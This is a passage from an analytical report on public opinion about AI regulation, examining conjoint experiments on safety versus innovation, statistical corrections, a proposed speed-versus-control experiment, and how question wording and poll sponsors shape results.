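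Most of these questions also treat a lead as the opposite of caution, although a country could use its lead to be careful. The AI Policy Institute, which advocates a more cautious path for AI, offered this option to 1,040 Americans in June 2024. According to TIME, 50% wanted the United States to use its advantage to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and tough testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China. The more popular option is attractive partly because it assumes that the United States could enforce safety rules on China, which sceptics of a slowdown doubt. Still, the result suggests that some people want their country to lead for the sake of safety, and a question that makes them choose between a lead and caution cannot measure this.

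A better question would state the terms of the delay. For example, pollsters could ask a random half of respondents whether American companies should delay their most advanced models by six months if Chinese companies would then be three months ahead for a year. They could tell the other half that China had agreed to the same delay, with inspectors in both countries. If many more people in the second group accepted the delay, the main obstacle to support would be China's behaviour rather than the delay itself.

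## What people choose when safety and control vary together

Someone who puts safety ahead of speed may want strict rules only if a government writes them, or may also accept strict rules from Google. To find out which, researchers have to vary the purpose of the rules and who writes them at the same time.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment designed to study this in seven countries. In December 2025, the survey company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults from its online panels, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) sets out the analysis that most political scientists now use for such experiments.

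### How the experiment worked

People compared proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features, and each feature had two versions:

- purpose: to strengthen people's safety against AI harms, or to strengthen technological innovation in AI
- author: government authorities or technology firms
- level: national or international

These combine into eight possible proposals (2 × 2 × 2). Each respondent saw two different proposals side by side, chosen at random. She said which she preferred, then rated each from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). She did this nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Before each set of three, she read a short passage about the benefits and risks. The one on warfare, for example, mentioned battlefield advantages as well as arms races and human responsibility. In total, respondents compared about 128,000 pairs.

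Someone who prefers national safety rules from a government to international innovation rules from technology firms may have chosen them for their purpose, their author or their level, so a single answer doesn't show which feature mattered. The computer assigned the features at random, so safety proposals were as likely as innovation proposals to come from a government, and as likely to be national. If people choose safety proposals more often over thousands of pairs, the difference must be due to the purpose.

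People chose proposals aimed at safety 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation 44% of the time. These shares are called marginal means. Changing a proposal's purpose from innovation to safety therefore made people about 12 percentage points more likely to choose it, a difference called an average effect. Changing its author from technology firms to government and changing its level from national to international each added about 3 points, roughly a quarter as much.

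The ratings suggest that these preferences were mild. The fitted model predicts an average rating of 4.8 out of 7 for the most popular combination and 4.5 for the least popular, which was innovation rules written by technology firms for a single country. Both ratings are above the neutral point of 4, so the average respondent slightly supported even the least popular combination.

### From marginal means to choices

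A marginal mean of 0.56 understates the preference for safety, because in many pairs both proposals had the same purpose. If both aim at safety, the respondent has to choose one and reject the other, so safety scores 50% in that pair whatever she thinks of it.

To see how often this happened, take any safety proposal. The computer could pair it with any of the seven others, and three of those also aim at safety. The two purposes therefore match in 3 of 7 pairs, or 43%, which is the share that Lundgren and Tallberg report. Let $q$ be the share of people who choose safety when the purposes differ. The marginal mean, 0.563 before rounding to two digits, is an average over both kinds of pair:

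$$0.563 = \frac{3}{7}\times 0.5 + \frac{4}{7}\times q.$$

Solving this gives $q \approx 0.61$, meaning that when one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, about 61% of choices went to safety. The same calculation gives about 53% both for government over technology firms and for international over national rules.

The table shows the calculation for each country. The percentages are calculated from rounded figures in the study's regression tables, and Lundgren and Tallberg did not publish them in this form. An asterisk marks a preference that chance could explain.

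| Country | Chose safety over innovation | Chose government over technology firms | Chose international over national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69% | 55% | 53% |
| Germany | 68% | 55% | 54% |
| United States | 65% | 52% | 50%* |
| South Africa | 62% | 47%* | 56% |
| Brazil | 58% | 48% | 54% |
| India | 53%* | 51%* | 55% |
| China | 51%* | 59% | 46% |
| All seven | 61% | 53% | 53% |

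People in every country surveyed preferred rules aimed at safety, but by very different margins. Americans cared a good deal about the purpose of the rules, slightly about who wrote them, and not measurably about whether they were national. Chinese respondents were almost evenly split on the purpose of the rules and cared most about having the government write them. They were also the only group to prefer national rules. Brazilians slightly preferred rules written by technology firms. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people are more open to private rules where the state is less equipped to govern complex technology.

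The row for all seven countries gives Germany about the same weight as China, so it does not describe world opinion. A different choice of countries could have produced a much larger or smaller preference for safety.

India's results are especially uncertain. Dynata's panel there included few people with little education, so some of them are weighted about 17 times as heavily as the average respondent. The estimates from the 2,060 Indian respondents are about as precise as those from a simple random sample of 307, by Kish's approximation. Without the weights, the preference for safety in India and China is too large to be easily explained by chance, but less educated people are then underrepresented.

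### Where the preferences were stronger

The preference for safety was about the same in all three areas of use, but the preferences for government-written rules and international rules varied. Government authorship made no clear difference in the workplace but added 4.6 points in policing and 3.4 in warfare. International rules had a 5-point advantage in warfare and only about 2 points in the other areas. This makes sense if people think about who is affected, since an employer's software mostly concerns its own staff, while one country's autonomous weapons threaten other countries.

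People who saw AI as a risk to society chose safety more often than people who saw it as an opportunity. Left-wing and right-wing respondents barely differed, even on whether government or industry should write the rules. Respondents who trusted technology companies still slightly preferred that government write them.

The largest social difference was between people who combined high education, high income and a professional or managerial job and people who had none of these. In the first group, the effect of safety was 8.5 points smaller and the effect of government authorship was 8.6 points larger. Senior officials and technology executives mostly belong to that group, so they may misjudge how much other people want safety if they rely on the views of their own circle. But Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

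The preference for government also depended on how far people were into the survey. It was 4 points stronger in the second area they considered than in the first, and 3 points stronger in the third. If the three positions were equally common, the overall effect of 2.9 points implies an effect of only about half a point in the first area. Perhaps people needed practice before they noticed the author, or perhaps the earlier passages about policing and weapons made them warier of industry. Either way, a shorter survey might have shown no preference for government. The effect of safety hardly changed with position.

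### When safety and control pull in different directions

Some proposals combined a popular purpose with an unpopular author and level. Lundgren and Tallberg estimated how well each combination would do with an additive model, which assumes that each feature raises or lowers a proposal's chances by the same amount whatever the other features are:

$$P(\text{chosen}) = 0.437 + 0.125\,S - 0.029\,F + 0.029\,I.$$

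Here $S$ is 1 for safety and 0 for innovation, $F$ is 1 if technology firms write the rules, and $I$ is 1 if the rules are international. National safety rules written by technology firms score 0.437 + 0.125 − 0.029, or about 0.53. International innovation rules written by governments score 0.437 + 0.029, or about 0.47. The table lists the scores for all eight combinations, again calculated from rounded figures.

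| Purpose | Author | Level | Predicted share of times chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Government | International | 0.59 |
| Safety | Technology firms | International | 0.56 |
| Safety | Government | National | 0.56 |
| Safety | Technology firms | National | 0.53 |
| Innovation | Government | International | 0.47 |
| Innovation | Technology firms | International | 0.44 |
| Innovation | Government | National | 0.44 |
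| Innovation | Technology firms | National | 0.41 |

Every safety proposal has a higher predicted share than every innovation proposal, where the share is how often people would choose a proposal over a random rival. If the effects also add up within a pair, about 56% of people would choose firms' national safety rules over governments' international innovation rules. The figure would be about 62% in the United States but about 46% in China, where most people would choose the governments' innovation rules. The finding that people put safety before control is therefore an average across countries, and it does not hold in China, one of the two countries that lead in AI.

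The assumption that effects add up seems reasonable. People may have liked safety rules slightly more when a government wrote them, but the extra effect was only 1 to 2 points, and chance could explain the smaller of the two estimates.

People may still care a good deal about who writes the rules. The survey told them that the firms' rules would strengthen safety and asked only whether they liked the proposal. In real life they might doubt that companies would write such rules. Humphreys (2025), in *Survey experiments*, points out that a conjoint experiment measures how people respond when one item on a list changes and the others stay the same, but in reality changing one may change the others too. In his example, a powerful politician may do well in an experiment that fixes how corrupt he is, although in reality power corrupts.

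Suppose someone cares only about safety, and thinks that governments write effective safety rules 70% of the time and companies 30% of the time. If she reads that both proposals would strengthen safety, she has no preference between them, but outside the experiment she would strongly prefer the government's. The 53% figure therefore measures how much people care about who writes the rules, apart from any effect on how well the rules work. That could be a small part of why people care who writes them.

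### Why a simple question finds more support for safety

In Gallup's 2025 survey, Americans preferred safety rules to faster development by 80% to 9%. That is 90% of those who chose a side, compared with 65% of Americans in the conjoint experiment. The two results are compatible, and several differences between the questions help explain the gap.

Gallup offered fast development with fewer rules as the alternative to safety. That option was less attractive than rules that would strengthen innovation, so some people who would reject it might accept such rules.

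Gallup's respondents also had only one thing to decide, whereas in the conjoint experiment a person who prefers safety may still choose an innovation proposal because a government would write it or because it is international. This design shows how people choose when they cannot have everything they want, but it lowers the share who choose safety.

People also make more mistakes in conjoint tasks than in ordinary survey questions. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) repeated eight well-known political science experiments with new American respondents and gave each person one of the tasks twice, a few moments apart. On average, only 77% made the same choice both times. In a separate survey with a week between the two rounds, the figure was about 80% for conjoint tasks and between 87% and 97% for ordinary questions on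 similar subjects.

These repeated answers make it possible to correct for mistakes. Suppose people pick the option they don't really prefer with probability $\tau$. They give the same answer twice if they are right both times or wrong both times, so the expected agreement is $1 - 2\tau(1-\tau)$. Agreement of 77% implies that $\tau$ is about 13%. Random mistakes pull every result towards 50%, and Clayton and colleagues show how to undo this. For the American preference for safety, their formula gives

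$$\frac{0.65 - 0.13}{1 - 2\times 0.13} \approx 0.70.$$

So mistakes might account for about 5 points of the 25-point gap between the two surveys, if Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents were as inconsistent as those in the eight repeated experiments. They may have been more consistent because they had only three features to compare, but nobody tested this by giving them the same task twice.

Many respondents were not reading closely. Near the start, a long question about news sources included an instruction to ignore the apparent question and select only radio and TikTok. About 39% of respondents failed this test, with rates of 44% among Americans and 53% among Indians. The test was demanding, and someone who skims a paragraph about newspapers may still read a three-line table. When Lundgren and Tallberg excluded everyone who had failed, the preferences became slightly stronger, as one would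 expect if inattentive people were answering roughly at random. People also chose the proposal on the left 56% of the time, but this bias cancels out because each feature appeared equally often on both sides.

### Average effects and majorities

The most serious objection to reading these results as public preferences is that an average effect combines how many people prefer something with how strongly they prefer it, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones.

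In a hypothetical example, five people choose between a proposal from a government and one from a group of technology firms. The two proposals may also differ in purpose, but in nothing else. Three people slightly prefer the firms as authors but care much more about safety, so the author affects their choice only when both proposals have the same purpose. The other two always choose the government's proposal.

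In half of these pairs the purposes match, and the first three people choose the firms. In the other half they choose whichever proposal aims at safety, and half of the time that is the government's. Altogether they choose the government's proposal 25% of the time, while the other two choose it 100% of the time. The average is

$$\frac{3\times 25\% + 2\times 100\%}{5} = 55\%.$$

The five people choose government 55% of the time, even though three of them prefer firms. That is more than the 53% in the actual experiment.

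Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, proved that this can happen even when everyone chooses rationally, and showed how to calculate limits on how many people hold a preference. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, objects that average effects also depend on the mix of proposals shown, as well as on people's preferences. For example, if the computer had never shown pairs with matching purposes, the same people with the same views would have produced an average effect for safety of about 22 points instead of 12.

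In the seven-country experiment, someone who prefers safety, other things being equal, will choose it in at least about 62.5% of the pairs where the purposes differ. In a quarter of those pairs the other two features match, so she chooses safety. In the rest, even if she cares more about the other features, she will still choose safety half of the time, because the safety proposal is equally likely to have the ones she prefers. By the same reasoning, someone who prefers innovation will choose safety at most about 37.5% of the time.

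If 61% of choices went to safety, the share of people who prefer it could be as low as 38% or as high as 98%. The low figure applies if those who prefer safety always choose it and the rest choose it as often as they can. For government authorship, the share could be anywhere from about a quarter to about 85%. An option needs more than about 69% of choices to guarantee that most people prefer it, and safety barely reaches that in Britain. These limits assume that people make no mistakes. Correcting for mistakes would raise the figures for Britain, Germany and the United States above the threshold.

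Direct questions are better than a conjoint experiment for finding out what a majority wants. Gallup's 80% is good evidence that most Americans prefer safety rules to speed, and the AI Policy Institute's 62% to 24% is better evidence than the conjoint result that most American likely voters prefer government standards to company ones. The conjoint experiment is useful for measuring how much each feature counts when people have to weigh several together. That matters in elections, because candidates support a whole set of policies and voters rarely change their vote over one they care little about.

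### Speed against concentration: no direct test

No published study appears to have asked people to choose between powerful AI that arrives sooner under the control of a few and powerful AI that arrives later under wider control. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) explained why it ran a poll by noting that preferences about AI oversight "have rarely been measured against the tradeoffs each entails".

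Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment comes closest to testing preferences on speed and control together, but it covered innovation and rule-making, which don't directly measure either. A government could support new medical uses of AI without speeding up frontier research, and safety rules cause no delay if companies can meet them in time. Who writes the rules also doesn't determine who controls AI. One company could own all the frontier models under strict government rules, or many small companies could follow a code they wrote together. None of the proposals mentioned how many firms or officials would have power. The questions also concerned AI at work, in policing and in war, not the pace at which laboratories build more capable systems.

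Other surveys measured views on speed and control separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people whether to accelerate AI progress, maintain its rate, slow it or pause it indefinitely. It also asked them whether companies, national governments or international bodies should manage most of the risks. Neither question covered which aim people would give up for the other. The December 2025 Fox News poll has the same limitation, with one question on careful or rapid development and another on who should regulate.

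*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) relates trust to support for slowing AI, which it measures by how far people agree with three statements, such as "I support government regulation that slows down AI development". This can show whether people who distrust AI companies are more likely to support slowing AI. But someone may distrust the companies and want slower AI because she fears accidents, without caring how many companies there are. Sargent and colleagues asked Americans whom they would trust to run advanced AI, but not how long they would wait for it.

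### An experiment that would measure the trade-off

A conjoint experiment could measure this trade-off if each option stated when powerful AI would arrive and who would control it. For an American sample, the introduction might read:

> Some experts expect AI that can do almost any work a person can do on a computer. Its benefits, such as new medical treatments, and its harms, such as lost jobs, would arrive with it. Below are two ways this could happen. Please assume that both are equally safe and that no other country would build such AI sooner. Which would you prefer?

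People would then see a table like this one:

| | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| When this AI becomes available | In 2 years | In 7 years |
| Who decides how it is built and used | The head of one American company | The heads of about 20 companies in several countries, each running its own AI |

The date could be 2, 4, 7 or 12 years away. The decision-maker should be one company, about 20 companies, the US government alone, or about 20 governments voting together. Researchers can then compare one company with 20, and one government with 20, to see whether people dislike concentrated control. If they compared only one company with 20 governments, they could not tell whether people disliked concentrated control or disliked companies.

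Suppose, to invent some numbers, that when both futures have the same date, 62% of people choose 20 companies over one. Wider control is then worth 12 points, because an even split would be 50%. Suppose also that when the same people are in control in both futures, only 35% choose the one that arrives five years later. The delay costs 15 points, or 3 points a year. If the effects add up, the delay that exactly offsets the attraction of wider control is

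$$\frac{62 - 50}{(50 - 35)/5} = \frac{12}{3} = 4 \text{ years}.$$

With these numbers, people would split evenly between AI controlled by one company in two years and AI controlled by 20 companies in six years. Economists use the same method, which they usually call a discrete choice experiment, to estimate how much people would pay for cleaner water or shorter hospital waits. Louviere, Flynn and Carson argue that many studies described as conjoint analysis are really discrete choice experiments.

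The estimate would be less precise than either number behind it. If the margins of error were 3 points on the 12 and 0.6 on the 3, the answer would be anywhere from about 2.7 to 5.3 years. Random mistakes by respondents would do little harm, because they shrink both effects by the same proportion and so leave the ratio unchanged. Researchers could check how common mistakes were by repeating the first pair at the end, as Clayton and colleagues recommend. None of their 9,472 respondents reported noticing the repetition.

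The calculation only works if people dislike delay. Since most Americans think AI is moving too fast, many might choose the later future even with the same people in control. If 55% did so, no number of years would offset the appeal of wider control, because delay would add to it. Researchers would have to report that result, then ask how much sooner AI would have to arrive before people rejected it despite wider control. People might also welcome two more years to prepare but resent ten, so researchers should estimate the effect of each delay separately before assuming that every extra year has the same effect.

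Researchers should also ask a simple question that avoids the problem with majorities. They could offer each person a choice between one company's AI in two years and 20 companies' AI after a further delay of one, two, five or ten years, with the length chosen at random. Suppose 64% accept a delay of one year, 52% two years, 40% five years and 25% ten years. On a straight line between the results for two and five years, support falls to half at about 2.5 years, which is the longest delay a majority would accept. That limit could well be shorter than the four years from the conjoint experiment if a minority cared enough about wider control to wait a very long time for it.

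Finally, the researchers could ask only a random half of the sample to assume that both futures are equally safe. The other half would be free to suppose that one company might cut corners, or that 20 companies might race each other. If this second group accepted a much longer delay than the first, they would want wider control partly because they expected it to make AI safer. If they accepted a shorter delay, they would probably regard concentrated control as safer, even if they disliked it for other reasons.

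## How question wording and answer options change the result

Rewording a question or changing its answer options can make a majority larger or smaller, or turn it into a minority. In polls about AI, most reversals have come from changing what people compare a proposal with. Adding an argument to the question has usually moved the result less.

Few AI polls have measured the effects of question wording and answer options by giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question. Most comparisons come from the same people answering two similar questions, or from separate polls that differ in several ways at once.

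### A middle option

Fox News asked about AI's pace twice in six weeks, using the same two polling firms and samples of about 1,000 registered voters. In December, Fox News (2025) asked what the top priority of American policy on AI development should be and offered two answers. Careful development to address risks within the United States drew 80%, and rapid advancement to stay ahead of China and other nations drew 19%. In January, Fox News (2026) asked about the speed at which the use of AI was progressing and offered three answers. According to RealClearPolling, 59% said too quickly, 33% the right pace and 6% too slowly.

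A third of voters were content with the pace in January. In December such people had to choose between caution and speed, and many evidently chose caution. If opinion did not change between the two polls, at least 21% of voters (80 − 59) wanted careful development but did not think AI was moving too quickly.

Fox also changed the wording, so the 21 points do not measure the effect of the middle option alone. The December question was about the goals of policy and mentioned China. The January question was about the use of AI, which includes chatbots in offices and schools as well as new models. In May 2026 Fox went back to two answers and asked whether regulation should put protecting the public or promoting innovation first. Balara reports 80% for protecting the public and 19% for innovation, the same split as in December, although the May choice involved neither speed nor China. The 80%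 may therefore reflect a general preference for caution more than a view about pace.

Even with a middle option, a majority still chose "too quickly", about ten times as many as chose "too slowly". Two polls from early 2023 on whether AI will do more good or harm differ much more. Monmouth University found that 9% of American adults expected more good than harm, 41% more harm than good, and 46% equal amounts of each. About three months later, Rethink Priorities (2023) found that 48% expected more good, 31% more harm, and 19% equal amounts.

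Rethink Priorities offered more answer options for degrees of good and harm, so people near the middle could lean one way without choosing a strong answer. This explains at most part of the reversal, because even among people who leaned one way, 18% were optimists in Monmouth's poll and 61% were in Rethink Priorities' poll. Monmouth also described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may bring hostile machines to mind, and Rethink Priorities recruited its respondents from Prolific, an online pool of volunteers.

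### What people compare a proposal with

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked likely voters to choose between three policies, two at a time. "No regulation" would leave users of AI responsible for any illegal activity and put no new duties on developers. Mandatory standards would require companies to build safeguards against extreme risks into their most advanced models. A ban would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had proved them safe.

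People preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. When standards were not an option, people preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%.

Standards beat both a ban and no regulation in two-way questions because they lie between the two. When a question leaves out either a ban or no regulation, people who favour the missing option usually choose standards over the opposite extreme, adding to the support standards already have. Voting theorists call an option that beats every other one in head-to-head comparisons a Condorcet winner.

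If people do rank the policies this way, the results also show their first choices. Only people who most want no regulation would choose it over standards, and 8% of voters did. By the same reasoning, 21% most want a ban. About 14% were unsure, which leaves about 57% who most want standards. When AIPI removed the standards option, the ban gained 42 points and no regulation gained 9, so people who wanted standards preferred a ban to no regulation by nearly five to one. Even Republicans chose the ban over no regulation, by 56% to 24%.

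A campaigner could accurately report that 63% of these voters chose a ban, and an opponent could just as accurately report that only 21% did. This also affects how to read polls on a pause, because AIPI's ban is close to a pause until AI is proven safe. The 67% who supported a pause in Verasight's 2025 poll had no other policy to choose from, and many might have preferred strict standards if Verasight had offered that option.

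The AI Policy Institute's (AIPI) wording probably increased support for standards. The description said that safeguards would stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control, and it mentioned no drawback. AIPI's report says its forced choices pair each option with its strongest objection, but in the questionnaire these three questions contain no objections. "No regulation" is also a weak alternative. When people chose between required and voluntary government review of new models, 65% chose required and 22% voluntary. Company-led standards did about as well as voluntary review, losing by 62% to 24%. Support for federal oversight varied with the question, from 59% to 78% across eight questions, but it always led by at least five to two.

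Support for keeping America's lead in AI depends even more on the alternative offered. In Fox's December poll, respondents preferred careful development to staying ahead of China by 61 points. But in AIPI's poll, 71% prioritized keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% prioritized developers' freedom to innovate. Most voters seem to value the lead more than the freedom of AI companies and less than safety.

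### The same ban with two different rivals

AIPI also asked about banning new data centres from the respondent's community, changing only the alternative to the ban between versions of the question. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific regulation, respondents preferred the ban by 57% to 21%. When it was data centres whose AI systems had to meet safety rules, they preferred the data centres by 47% to 38%. Support for the ban fell from 49% to 29% among Republicans. Democrats favoured the ban by 63% to 19% in the first version and split evenly, at 44% each, in the second.

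The second alternative included safety requirements, security standards, transparency, protection against extreme risks, and help for workers who lose their jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, opponents of local data centres raised concerns about electricity bills, water use and noise, which none of these measures would address. Some voters may have chosen the ban to protest against unregulated AI rather than data centres themselves. Others may have preferred a compromise once they saw one.

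Mentioning a cost can reduce support. In a Politico poll described by RealClearPolling, 37% would support a new data centre in their area and 28% would oppose it. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. A company that leaves higher energy bills out of its question and a campaign group that includes them could therefore both publish accurate figures that favour their own side.

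### Rating proposals one at a time

When people rate each proposal separately, they can support incompatible ones. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 73% of 2,000 American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. About as many supported regulating it like pharmaceuticals, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers could prove the AI safe. At least 37% therefore supported both slow development and a pause (73 + 64 − 100), although a company cannot do both at once.

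Bryson Gillette, which ran the survey, found that regulating AI like software was also more popular than a pause. But most software can be sold without official approval, while a new medicine needs years of trials. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in this group, so some must have supported both.

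A person can reasonably support several approaches. They might want a pause now and slow development later, or prefer every listed approach to the present one.

The survey also made people choose one position, and only 5% wanted advanced AI developed "as quickly as possible". The Future of Life Institute describes this as 5% support for the status quo of fast, unregulated development. But people could also choose development through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to what companies were doing. In Bryson Gillette's tables, the two answers total 17% for AI that matches human experts and 16% for AI that far exceeds them. Support for the status quo was therefore probably about three times the 5% figure, though still low.

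A majority still favored caution in the Future of Life Institute's question: 57% thought that expert-level AI should never be developed or should wait until it was controllable and safe, and 64% thought the same of superhuman AI. Far fewer, 21%, chose a ban over standards in AIPI's question, where the ban would cover any system even slightly more powerful than today's. The Future of Life Institute's respondents had also just read descriptions of much more capable AI and rated a list of dangers that included human extinction.

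Another reason why ratings run high is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it proposes. Some people agree out of politeness, and others because agreeing takes less thought than looking for an objection. To measure acquiescence, a pollster can give a random half of the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose a share $a$ of people agree with anything, and a share $t$ of the rest really hold the view in question. Then the shares who agree with the two statements are

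$$a+(1-a)t \qquad\text{and}\qquad a+(1-a)(1-t).$$

They add up to $1+a$. If 70% of one half agreed that companies should slow AI down, and 50% of the other half agreed that companies should not, the sum would be 120% and $a$ would be 20%. Among everyone else, real support for slowing would be (70 − 20) ÷ 80, or about 63%. (This assumes that everyone answers and that nobody disagrees with everything.)

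The sponsors of AI polls rarely include such opposites. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by TechNet, a network of technology executives, gave registered voters nine statements in a row about AI rules, all favouring national standards, easier conditions for small companies or limits on the states. Between 60% and 72% agreed with each. In the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) from the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of big technology companies, 69% agreed that AI would reduce job opportunities and 63% that it would expose young people to harmful content. People can sincerely believe all of these things, but figures this similar are little help in telling which ones they care about.

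In AIPI's polling, 82% of respondents agreed with the statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. When the same people had to choose between a ban on more powerful systems and standards, only 21% chose the ban. The two answers are consistent because the ban would also stop systems less advanced than that, but the 82% does not measure support for stopping development now.

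Wording also affects answers to questions about control. AIPI found that likely voters supported working with other countries on shared safety standards by 55% to 26%, after reading arguments on both sides. Fox's May question, which made voters choose between coordination and acting independently, had split them almost evenly. Republicans supported cooperation by 49% to 33% in AIPI's poll, but most preferred acting independently in Fox's. AIPI's question compared the standards to agreements on aviation safety, which may have raised support. It also did not present acting independently as an attractive alternative.

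In a July 2026 YouGov poll for the Little Tech Association, which represents smaller technology firms, 71% of adults thought big technology companies had too much power. Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* reports that only 2% thought they had too little. When Fox asked in June whether big tech or big government was the greater threat, big tech led by a much smaller margin, 5 points. Someone who thinks big tech has too much power can still see government as the greater threat.

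### Arguments inside the question

On April 3, 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had just called for. Respondents read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter in favour of it. The question quoted the signatories' fears but gave no opposing view. 69% supported a pause, 13% opposed it and 18% were unsure.

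Later that month YouGov tested whether this wording had biased the result by giving three groups different versions of the question. Support was 58% with no argument, 61% with only the signatories' argument, and 60% with arguments on both sides, so the wording made almost no difference. But support differed by 8 points between YouGov's two polls even when both gave only the signatories' argument. Something else about the polls, perhaps who answered or which questions came before, mattered more than the argument.

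Rethink Priorities also asked about the pause that April and found 51% in support, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% who did not know. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and that others disagreed. Rethink Priorities thinks this more neutral wording may explain the lower support, but offering a neutral answer probably also mattered, since people without a strong view could choose it. Among those who took a side, support was 67%, compared with 74% in YouGov's version with both arguments, where 21% of all respondents were opposed. These results are all more than three years old, so they show how wording affected answers about a new subject, not what people think of a pause now.

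The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) reports an experiment on whether support for a publicly run technology hub depends on the reason given for it. In September 2023, a random half of 1,006 American adults read that some policymakers feared big companies would develop AI for profit rather than for society, and proposed the hub to work on public problems. The other half read that big companies might limit competition and abuse their power, and that the hub would compete with them. Support was 76% when the hub was described as a public service and 73% when it was described as a competitor. With about 500 people in each half, chance could easily produce a 3-point difference.

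However, both versions gave only reasons to support the hub, so the experiment shows that two favourable arguments worked about equally well. It does not show how either would do against an objection, such as the cost or the risk that officials would run the hub badly. As with the three versions of the pause question, the result is evidence only about the particular arguments people read.

An objection made a bigger difference to another proposal in the same survey. When the only argument given was that a dedicated team of AI experts could improve public services and advise federal agencies, 77% supported having one. The survey then presented the argument that government was already too big and should use private contractors, along with the reply that contractors serve their own financial interests, and support fell to 62%. It fell only from 86% to 82% among Democrats, but from 65% to 44%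 among Republicans, leaving a majority of Republicans opposed.

The researchers asked everyone both questions instead of randomly assigning half the sample to each. They also changed the format, first asking people whether they supported or opposed the team, then having them choose between it and contractors. The 21-point fall among Republicans could therefore come from the argument about big government, the new alternative, or both. It still suggests that an argument matters most when it connects an unfamiliar proposal to a dispute people already have views on. Americans had argued about the size of government for decades, but had heard of a pause in AI research only weeks before YouGov asked them about it.

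### Who pays for the question

Sponsors with opposite aims have published seemingly opposite results about whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI. Industry-backed groups want Congress to do this. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes one group's plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign.

From November 22–24, 2025, TechNet asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between a single national policy on AI development and 50 states "mandating their own development policies". They preferred the national policy by 71% to 29%. Voters then answered a series of questions that mostly presented TechNet's arguments, including that conflicting state laws would hurt small companies and help China. When TechNet repeated the original question, support for the national policy was only 4 points higher, at 75%. TechNet lists the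 later figure first among its key findings.

The lack of a "not sure" option also made TechNet's figures look more decisive. On the nine statements where voters could say they did not know, 16% to 22% did. Many of these voters probably had no firm view on national and state policy either, but the survey counted each of them as taking a side.

At almost the same time, YouGov (2025) asked 14,928 adults more plainly whether they would support the federal government blocking states from passing their own AI laws. It found 34% in support, 36% opposed and 30% not sure. *Americans Reject AI Preemption in NDAA 3 to 1*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that opposes blocking state laws, reports much stronger opposition in another YouGov poll. When asked about Congress adding such a provision to a military spending bill, 57% of voters opposed it and 19% favoured it.

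Some people may have objected to putting AI rules in a military bill. But that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the institute had found similar opposition in June with a question that didn't mention the bill. That poll, reported in *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (Toscano and Bailey, 2025), asked about legislation to block state AI rules for ten years. The institute polled voters rather than all adults, and voters may follow such disputes more closely.

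Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety and also opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws, put its argument in the answer option. *Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban on State AI Laws* reports that 70% of voters thought Congress should not prohibit state AI and technology rules because this could roll back protections for children. A voter who wanted to protect children but preferred national rules had no good way to answer. The result is therefore better evidence that voters want children protected than that they want states to do it.

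A question with a middle option largely reconciles TechNet's poll results with those of its opponents. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, half of likely voters chose the middle option, which would let states regulate AI until Congress passed a federal law. Including those who would bar state rules altogether, 66% would have states give way either immediately or once a federal law passed. That is 77% of those with an opinion, close to TechNet's 75%. But 70%, including the same half, would let states regulate for now. That is 81% of those with an opinion. In the Institute for Family Studies' poll, 75% of those who took a side opposed blocking state rules. TechNet asked which rules voters wanted eventually, while its opponents asked whether to remove existing state rules before those were in place.

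Poll sponsors on both sides of the debate over AI's pace influence results through the alternatives they offer. Even so, sponsors who oppose restrictions have struggled to find majorities for speed. When the conservative America's New Majority Project asked which was the greater risk to their safety, more Americans chose Chinese leadership in AI than rapid American development, but the group concedes that rapid development "is still a minority position". The Center for Data Innovation's 2024 poll did find more support for speed than for caution, but its cautious option had other countries taking the lead. Safety advocates have also chosen wording that suits them. AIPI, for example, asked about standards without mentioning any downside.

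| Poll of Americans | Question | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | Top priority for AI policy | Careful development / rapid advancement | 80% / 19% |
| Fox News, January 2026 | Pace of AI use | Too quickly / right pace / too slowly | 59% / 33% / 6% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Approach to regulation | Standards / no regulation | 78% / 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Approach to regulation | Standards / temporary ban | 66% / 21% |
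| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Approach to regulation | Temporary ban / no regulation | 63% / 17% |
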